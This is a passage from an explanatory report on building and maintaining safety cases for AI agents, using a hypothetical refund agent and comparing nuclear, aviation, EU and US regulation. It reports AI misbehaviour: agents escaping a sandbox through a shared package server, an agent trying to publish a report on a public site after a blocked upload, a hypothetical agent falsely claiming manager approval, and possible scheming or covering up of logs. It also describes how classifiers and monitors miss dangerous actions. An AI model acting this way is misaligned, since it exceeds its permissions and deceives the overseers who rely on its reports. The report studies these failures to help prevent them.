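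Finding numbers for either method was difficult. Many parts concern future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model, and there is no record from which to calculate a probability. Experts can offer judgments, but outsiders can't reproduce them or always see the reasons for them. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, but developers of advanced AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much is enough.

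To make the judgments easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues used language models as the expert panel in a version of the Delphi method, which normally collects and refines the estimates of human experts. Other people can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, but it could give the same wrong answer every time, especially if the models share a blind spot. The researchers still recommend assessing confidence, because doing so exposes weak points and helps a developer decide which doubts to address first. They also want people from outside the company to look for flaws in the argument.

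For the refund shop, the risk from an error in the argument can easily exceed the risk calculated in it. Suppose an engineer puts q at 0.00001, and the shop is 95% confident in the engineer's reasoning. The shop guesses that if the reasoning is wrong, the cap has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, which is 50 times the engineer's figure. Expected losses rise from $4,040 to about $6,000 a day, and nearly all of the increase comes from two guesses, the 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the 1% chance that the cap then fails.

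The shop would do better to reduce M than to spend a long time improving those guesses. The separate limit at the payment provider would bring M down to $12,000. The expected loss would then be about $4,800 a day even if the server's cap failed on one day in ten, as long as whatever broke that cap did not also remove the provider's limit.

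## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

The refund shop's calculations are based on the agent, tools and customers it had at the time. Suppose that on day 20 the shop gives the agent a tool that issues gift cards of up to $50, to settle small complaints without a refund. The payment server doesn't count gift cards, so a hijacked agent could give away $50 in each of 20,000 cases a day, or $1 million. The $10,000 cap still works and the proof about the server is still correct, but the bound no longer covers everything the agent can give away.

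### Which changes undo which evidence

A re-assessment trigger is an event or date that requires someone to recheck part of the safety case. The shop should choose its triggers before launch, because a manager who wants the gift-card tool by Friday is badly placed to judge whether it needs a review.

| Change | Evidence it can undo | Trigger for the shop | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, credential or connected agent | Harm bound | Before anyone switches it on | The list of what the agent can reach, including combinations |
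| New model version, system prompt (standing instructions) or fine-tune | Tendency estimate | Before all customers meet it | Tendency tests, then a small live trial |
| New group of users or kind of case | Tendency estimate | Before opening to a new group, or when false claims pass 600 a day | The weights, and tests of the new cases |
| Better prompting or more run-time compute | Inability argument | When the token budget doubles, when a better method becomes public, and every three months | Capability tests with the new method and budget |
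| New staff or procedures | Harm bound | When the person who answers alarms changes | An unannounced drill |

The trigger of 600 false claims a day is based on the earlier estimate of two wrong refunds among 400 false claims a day. If the mix of tricks stays the same, 1,000 false claims a day would produce five wrong refunds, the most the owner will accept. A trigger at 600 therefore leaves some time to react.

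Some changes belong in more than one row. For example, a new model version may be better at breaking into the payment server, which would weaken both the bound and the tendency estimate. The changes in the last row are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

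Inability arguments need to be rechecked by a fixed date because they can fail even if the shop changes nothing. If someone publishes a prompting method that doubles hacking scores, a fraudster who controls the agent's input could try it the next day.

A supplier might also update a rented model without telling the shop. The shop could catch this by running the same 200 false claims every night. It would expect one wrong payment at the current failure rate of 0.5%, and ten if the rate rose to 5%.

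### How access and supervision change in use

Access often widens through small decisions that nobody reviews. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action, but users can create standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule by June 2026. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program to run. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

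Each of these rules counts as new access when bounding harm. The shop would miss them if it rechecked the bound only when someone announced a change. It could have software compare the agent's live permissions with the approved list every night.

People also supervise less closely as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Part of the difference may be because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

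Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but users weren't necessarily watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

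Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of agent turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits contributed as well as new capabilities. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled, so a shift in the user base can look like a change in how people use an agent.

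The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. This difference matters for safety because agents in the Hugging Face incident pushed hardest against their limits on difficult tasks.

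Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous one in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

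In the same experiment, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier works better than constant approval prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic's classifier, like Noyan's permission classifier, can't support a harm bound.

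In August 2026 Anthropic made this classifier the default on several plans. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The winter figures therefore describe a style of supervision that is already going out of use.

The shop also relies on employees to review refunds above the cap. If they were as inattentive as testers who had seen 50 prompts, they would stop only one wrong refund in 20. The shop can measure their catch rate by adding a few known false claims to the queue each week, and could treat a rate below 80% as another trigger.

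### How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model gives the best available evidence on this question. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at how the model behaved in use. They also applied the method to earlier releases. They compared the method with a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

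When a type of forbidden content later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed by that much, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

A much cheaper method, which assumes that each failure rate stays the same as the previous model's, predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the replays did. The replays gave better estimates for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, because many rates had hardly changed. They gave better estimates for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This suggests that the refund shop could use last month's live failure rate as its forecast while little has changed, and pay for a replay when it switches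 models.

Even an unchanged model doesn't have a fixed failure rate. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one release was in use than between successive releases. OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during those periods, so changes in users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation.

These results come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, its coding agent and anything customers build with its API, which is where a refund agent would normally run. It also cautions that the results don't show that forecasts stay accurate after a large change in what a model can access. When the shop adds the gift-card tool, old conversations can't show how the agent will use it, so the tendency estimate needs new tests as well.

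### What a clean record adds

Records of real use avoid the problem of realism because the customers and the money are real. Suppose the agent handles 1.2 million cases over 60 days and nobody finds a wrong refund. The 3/n formula then gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5 wrong refunds per million cases, but only if somebody would have noticed every wrong refund.

If employees audited a random 1% of cases and found nothing wrong, the shop has only 12,000 clean cases as evidence, and the ceiling is 2.5 per 10,000. More generally, if people would notice a share d of wrong refunds and have noticed none in n cases, the ceiling is about 3/(n × d).

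| Wrong refunds that someone would notice | Ceiling on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 per million | 0.05 | $10 |
| 10% | 25 per million | 0.5 | $100 |
| 1% | 2.5 per 10,000 | 5 | $1,000 |

An agent that paid two wrong refunds a day would pay 120 in 60 days, and a 1% audit would miss all of them about 30% of the time.

The shop could do much better by auditing every refund instead of 1% of all cases. The 1% audit checks 200 cases a day, most of which are questions about deliveries. The cap allows at most 250 refunds of $40 a day, so auditors could check them all and miss no payment. At four minutes each, checking all 250 would cost $500 a day instead of $400 and could lower the ceiling by a factor of up to 100, if the auditors can recognise false claims.

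Complaints are a poor substitute for audits because they mainly reveal one kind of error. An honest customer will probably complain if the agent refuses a refund, but a fraudster who gets a $200 refund won't report the mistake.

The calculation also assumes the same agent ran for all 60 days. If the shop rewrote the system prompt on day 45, only the last 15 days count as evidence about the new version, and the ceiling rises to 10 per million even if somebody would notice every error.

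A clean record is weaker evidence that a limit works. If daily refunds never went above $7,000, the server never had to enforce the $10,000 cap, so the record doesn't show whether it would. The record can't support an inability argument either. Anthropic found that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, so an ability may never appear in the logs because nobody asked the agent to use it.

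Logs may also be wrong. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts and written reasoning as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them. He adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior. The shop can check its logs against the payment provider's statement, which the agent can't edit.

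Public incident counts have a different weakness, because nobody knows how many uses they came from. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The rise could reflect more misbehaviour, more use of agents, or more attention to the subject in a month when OpenAI's agents were in the news. The count is useful for finding new kinds of failure to test, but it can't show how often failures occur per use.

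### Investigating a near miss

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Anthropic describes one from its own offices. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. The attempt is still evidence of what the model tends to do when the approved method fails.

In July 2026, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after agents act against people's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them, and they cover three subjects:

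- What happened: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together.
- How widespread the tendency is: whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and how it behaves in similar situations.
- What in training caused it: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

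To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests ablation, which means removing part of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take months, so a narrower one might establish the basic facts first.

The cause of a bad action matters because it may be innocent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it. A developer who misjudges the cause may retrain a model that only misread its instructions, or may dismiss a dangerous tendency as a misunderstanding and leave it in place.

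Investigations so far have had much less time and access than METR's list requires. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had only six days at OpenAI to analyze the Hugging Face incident, which is enough to learn a good deal about what happened but not how training produced it. Anthropic later agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents.

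Those incidents also show how hard it is to measure how widespread a behaviour is. Claude got into other organisations' systems during the hacking tests that unintentionally gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

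It is reassuring that the scan found all four known incidents, but this is a weak test. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour, one of which was motivated reasoning. Correcting the network settings fixes the models' access but not their tendency towards motivated reasoning, which could show up again wherever another agent has a similar opportunity.

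The refund shop can investigate on a smaller scale. Suppose the server rejects a $200 refund, and the agent falsely writes in its case notes that a manager has already approved the payment. An employee happens to phone the manager, so the shop doesn't pay the refund.

The shop first saves the transcript, the settings and the server's log. It then searches 60 days of notes and finds 12 false claims of approval. The agent had a reason to make such a claim only after a rejection, so the relevant rate is the share of rejections that led to a false claim, not the share of all 1.2 million cases. If there were 3,000 rejections, that rate is 0.4%, and two days with 150 rejections each after a sale would probably produce at least one false note.

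The shop can't examine the model's training, so it should send the case to the developer. It can still test whether its own instructions contributed. If the system prompt tells the agent to resolve every case, the shop can replay the 3,000 rejections with and without that line. If removing the line cuts false notes from 12 to 1, the shop should remove it permanently. The agent then has a new system prompt, so the shop has to repeat its tendency tests and restart its count of clean days.

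## What regulators require and what they could require

The refund shop checks its cap and repeats its tests voluntarily. Nuclear and aviation regulators have demanded such work for decades. They ask for both limits on the worst case and estimates of what is likely to go wrong.

### Nuclear plants

American rules have long required the designer of a water-cooled reactor to assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, however unlikely that is. The designer has to show by calculation that emergency cooling will keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if the plant loses grid power and one more component fails. The designer does similar work for smaller breaks and a list of other accidents.

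This has the form of a harm bound. If the accident is on the list and the calculation describes the plant correctly, the fuel stays below the limit. The bound doesn't cover accidents that are missing from the list. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted although no large pipe had broken. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that came was about 14 metres high.

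Regulators therefore ask for probabilities as well. An analyst estimates how often an event such as a leak happens and multiplies that by the chance that each safety system then fails. If a leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, that sequence of failures damages the core once in a million years. Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives the plant's overall frequency of core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century for 100 reactors, and a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release of radioactivity.

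The two methods catch different mistakes. Four years before Three Mile Island, a probabilistic study for the regulator found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break that the rules focused on. But an analyst can't assign a probability to a path to an accident that nobody has thought of, and probability estimates for the rarest events depend heavily on judgment.

### Aircraft

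Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe tie the allowed frequency of a failure to its worst effect:

| Worst effect of the failure | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |

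The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators took that rate as the total allowance, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

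Nobody can show a failure rate of one in a billion by testing, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The main software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how engineers develop and check a program instead of setting a failure rate. More objectives apply when a failure would be worse. For example, engineers must be able to trace all the code to written requirements. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A supplement allows formal proof in place of some tests.

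Aircraft certification depends on classifying each failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing itself, so no outsider effectively challenged that assumption.

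### Where AI differs

An aircraft's flight-control software has one job, so engineers can work out what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model may answer refund requests at one company and write code for a power station at another, so its developer can't classify a failure without knowing where it will occur. There is also no agreed unit of exposure comparable to a flight hour, since a conversation might last a minute and an agent's task might last a week.

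Nobody can trace a model's weights to written requirements, so most of the 71 software objectives have no obvious equivalent for the model itself. A supplier may replace a model several times a year, whereas an aircraft design stays in service for decades. Regulators did not write nuclear or aviation rules for a component that might look for a way to bypass its own safety systems.

These differences matter much less for the ordinary software around a model. The refund shop's payment server has one job and a written specification, and its engineers can list what might break it. A regulator could require that no single failure disable both the server's cap and the payment provider's separate limit, as aviation regulators require that no single failure cause a catastrophic one.

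### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official rules on evidence about advanced AI are in one chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter. The rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the drafters expected them to apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They don't cover the refund shop, but they may cover the company that trained the shop's model.

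| Part of the chapter | What the developer does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluates the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects | Mostly capability and tendency tests |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimates the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or words | A combination of all the evidence |
| Measure 4.1 | Sets measurable risk tiers based on capability, to which it may add propensity, and allows a safety margin | Mainly evidence of inability |
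| Measure 5.1 | Chooses safeguards, which may include quantitative safety guarantees | A harm bound, if the developer wants one |
| Measure 7.2 | Justifies its decision and lists foreseeable conditions that would undo the justification | Declared assumptions |

This scheme is based mainly on capability. A developer must define tiers by what the model can do, including at least one above the level the model has reached. Including tendencies in the tiers is optional, but they can still affect the final decision, which must take account of all the evidence. However, a developer could argue from the "and/or" in Measure 3.2 that a particular risk needs no propensity test.

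This made more sense when developers could plausibly say that their models couldn't cause the worst harms. GPT-6 Astra has reached the top tier for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. A developer in that position would have to define a higher tier, and the case for release would then rest on safeguards.

The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and people who get past the safeguards, but the chapter gives no figure for how wide it should be. The risk estimate can be just as imprecise, since the examples of acceptable formats include the single word "moderate" as well as a range of percentages and euros. Two developers could both call the same risk "moderate" and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

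The chapter lists quantitative guarantees only as one of eight examples of safeguards. It is firmer about limits when it covers security, where it treats a model that copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat and asks for sandboxes or an alternative that achieves the same purpose. But it calls for outsiders to validate security measures only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. In July 2026, OpenAI had ample expertise and a sandbox, and its agents still escaped through the package server.

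Measure 7.2 is probably the most useful for anyone judging a safety case, because it requires the developer to state in advance what would prove the case wrong. New tools, more run-time computing power, a near miss or better evaluation methods can all require the developer to update its report. If a planned change to the model would undermine the report's justification, the developer has to finish the update before offering the changed version. Developers of leading models also have to update their reports at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Under a rule like this, the refund shop would have caught its gift-card mistake.

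Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators who study a model after release can publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had only four months to show how it will enforce a text that relies heavily on the word "appropriate". The chapter's chairs wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit leading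 experts.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but lets developers choose what evidence to use. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

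The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't require developers to bound the harm a system could do or estimate what it tends to do. A developer with a fairly weak framework could comply with the law as long as it followed the framework and didn't mislead anyone about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be about 300 times as much.

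*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach California took in SB 53. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules while officials check what companies say. The report acknowledges that California still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

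New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has a similar framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The New York act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. An earlier version of the bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban, and neither New York nor California requires a developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

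### The White House accord

The main federal step since the summer's incidents is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they weren't meant to have. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

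Protection against unintended access is a limit, so the accord covers the kind of failure that happened at OpenAI. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Other governments have also relied on advice. Australia's November guidance on test environments, for instance, recommends controls but doesn't require them.

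### Requiring bounds for the gravest harms

Some people want regulators to demand a proven or quantified bound before allowing a developer to risk a catastrophe. They argue that society can't learn by trial and error from a harm it can't undo. Testing can't replace a bound, because it can't show that a failure is rare enough, and a capable model may recognise when it is being tested. Nuclear and aviation regulators faced the same problem and put the burden of proof on the company that wanted to operate. A requirement would also give developers a reason to fund the methods still needed to produce such bounds. While guarantees are optional, a developer that invests in them falls behind its competitors.

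The main reply is that nobody can meet such a requirement for a general-purpose model. Guaranteed safe AI, the research programme that aims at such proofs, has made far more progress on checking proofs than on describing the world. A regulator that insisted on a number would either stop all advanced models or receive experts' guesses.

Supporters can answer that if nobody can show a model is safe enough, stopping is the correct result. Whether that is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much good the model would do, and people disagree widely about both. Partial guarantees are also possible. Nobody can prove that a model will never help with an attack, but a developer can limit which networks its own agents reach and have someone check those limits.

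### Requiring disclosure while methods mature

The opposite view is that regulators should ask for evaluation results and incident reports now and wait before fixing a standard of safety. Cotra, who took part in the six-day investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on the alignment benchmarks it reports. She finds it hard to bound the risk confidently even for the next few months.

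If the methods are this unsettled, a rule written today might require the wrong test. Three years ago, a regulator might well have required multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, which reveal little about an agent that looks for ways around a sandbox. Publishing the evidence lets many researchers look for flaws in it, and standards can develop from that debate.

But disclosure alone doesn't stop anybody from releasing a dangerous model. A company can publish an accurate report, conclude that the risk is low, and go ahead. Waiting for mature methods could also go on indefinitely, because the methods have to change as models do. If the regulator doesn't say when a standard will replace disclosure, developers have little reason to hurry.

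Transparency also conflicts with confidentiality, which is already a practical problem. Some of the most informative evidence would help competitors or attackers, so companies are unwilling to publish it.

### Giving outside assessors deep access

A third proposal is meant to solve that problem by letting a few outsiders see what the public can't. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers give independent evaluators the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee has. The evaluators should start with how the company monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls the agents have, and how well the models are aligned. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. They would provide evidence both about limits on the harm agents could do, such as permissions,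 and about what the models tend to do.

Access matters because testing a model from outside misses much of its risk. In May, Apollo Research (2026) noted that several companies let outsiders test models before release, but only voluntarily. An outside tester could have asked OpenAI's research model thousands of questions without learning that its sandboxes shared a package server.

In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about models undermining their own developers:

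- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- The company would detect any reasoning that led towards it.

Only someone with access to training data and internal logs can check most of these claims. They would make an estimate of what the model tends to do much stronger, but they don't limit what it could do if the estimate were wrong. Saying that a model "never attempted" something means only that nobody noticed an attempt, so a monitor that reads a tenth of the logs supports a much weaker claim than one that reads them all. The claim about detecting bad reasoning will get harder to support if models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

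METR has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team will have employee-like access and will publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, meaning they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Two recent reviews show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's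 models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's approach to risk assessment, published in October, gives METR the right to tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on what was removed. This right proved important within weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently if they could have seen it.

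Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's, and SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

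Evaluators may also lack political trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An honest evaluator can still fail to convince people who distrust the groups it is tied to.

A law could address several of these objections by giving assessors a right of access, paying them from a levy on all developers, and letting a public body choose them and read the unredacted report. It couldn't quickly increase the number of qualified assessors, and it wouldn't resolve Cotra's complaint that they have no agreed standard to apply.

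### A graded rule

Regulators could combine these proposals, for example by requiring safety cases to rely more on limits that outsiders have checked when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. Every safety case would still need to give evidence of what the system tends to do and state all its assumptions.

To apply the rule, a regulator would first ask how bad things could get if the model misbehaved at every opportunity and no limit worked:

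| Harm without limits | What the case must show | Who checks the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Small, and easy to repair | An acceptable measured tendency | The organisation using the system |
| More than those affected could absorb or undo | Harm stays tolerable even if the model always misbehaves | Outside testers |
| Catastrophic, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The same, even after any one limit fails | Assessors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays |

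The requirement to stay safe when one limit fails comes from nuclear and aviation rules, and the figures that define a catastrophe are close to California's. No government has adopted the rule in this form.

### The rule and the refund agent

Without limits, the refund agent could pay out $4 million a day, which the shop couldn't absorb, so the middle row applies. The cap limits the loss to $10,000 a day, which the owner has agreed to accept. But the case has to cover 90 days, and an agent that misbehaved every day would cost the shop $900,000. The shop would therefore also have to show that someone would stop the agent in time. If the owner can bear a total loss of $30,000, an unannounced drill has to show that employees notice the problem and stop the agent within three calendar days.

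Customer records need more attention than money, because a leaked address can't be made private again. To protect them, the shop would rely on its restricted lookup tool and on starting each case with an empty memory. Outside testers would try to get one customer's data through another customer's case.

The rule also exposes a harm that the cap doesn't limit. The agent can promise a customer $5,000 in a message, and a court might hold the shop to it. Software could block any message that names a sum other than the approved refund, though it would probably miss sums written in slang, such as "five grand". The shop might do better to have the payment server write every sentence about money.

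Evidence of what the agent tends to do is still necessary because the limits would not stop it from refusing every honest customer. The shop would keep its target of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 4,000 cases and its list of assumptions, and it would have to revise both before adding a gift-card tool.

Suppose two outside testers charge $10,000 to attack the payment server and the lookup tool. Over 90 days, that is about $111 a day. If they find a flaw that would have broken the cap on one day in 1,000, fixing it saves up to $4,000 a day in expected losses, or about $400 if most such failures would have been harmless breakdowns. If there is such a flaw to find, the test looks worthwhile either way.

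A small shop with a $500 cap could hardly justify the same fee. Its payment provider could run the cap instead and pay for one test on behalf of all the shops it serves. A $10,000 test spread across 10,000 shops costs one dollar per shop.

If 1,000 shops use the same model and a trick spreads among fraudsters overnight, each shop might lose only $10,000, but together they would lose $10 million. No single shop would notice this danger because its own case would look fine, so the model's supplier would have to report the total.

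### The rule and a frontier model

A model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra clearly belongs in the bottom row, and the result depends on where people use it.

A developer can limit what an AI system is able to do inside its own company. OpenAI's arrangement before July would have failed the test because one package server connected everything. Its two separate layers of network isolation might now pass the test for high-risk work, if outsiders confirm that no shared login or server can defeat both. Much of the industry would have had trouble passing in early 2026, when METR saw none of four leading companies impose strict, universal limits on their agents' permissions.

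Anthropic would also have had to rebuild its February argument, because that argument relied mainly on the model's tendencies. Where the safeguards were weak, as they were against sabotage of government decisions, the company would have had to restrict the model's use or find limits that worked.

When the public can use the model through a developer's servers, the rule becomes much harder to meet. The developer can filter requests, but a filter that judges meaning is only as good as its measured error rate. It can also admit only vetted customers and cap their use. That reduces the number of possible attackers, though a vetted customer may be dishonest or have its account stolen. No such arrangement firmly bounds the damage from a cyberattack.

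A regulator could keep such models off the market, but defenders would lose a tool that finds flaws before attackers do. It could instead allow an exception if the developer states openly that its case rests on estimates, and if a public official accepts the remaining risk. This would at least move the decision from the company that profits to someone who answers to the people at risk.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights would have to show that the model can't do the dangerous task, even after outsiders fine-tune it for that task and test it. A model like Astra would fail, so the rule would effectively ban releasing its weights. Weaker models could still pass, with a suitable safety margin.

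### What the rule would cost

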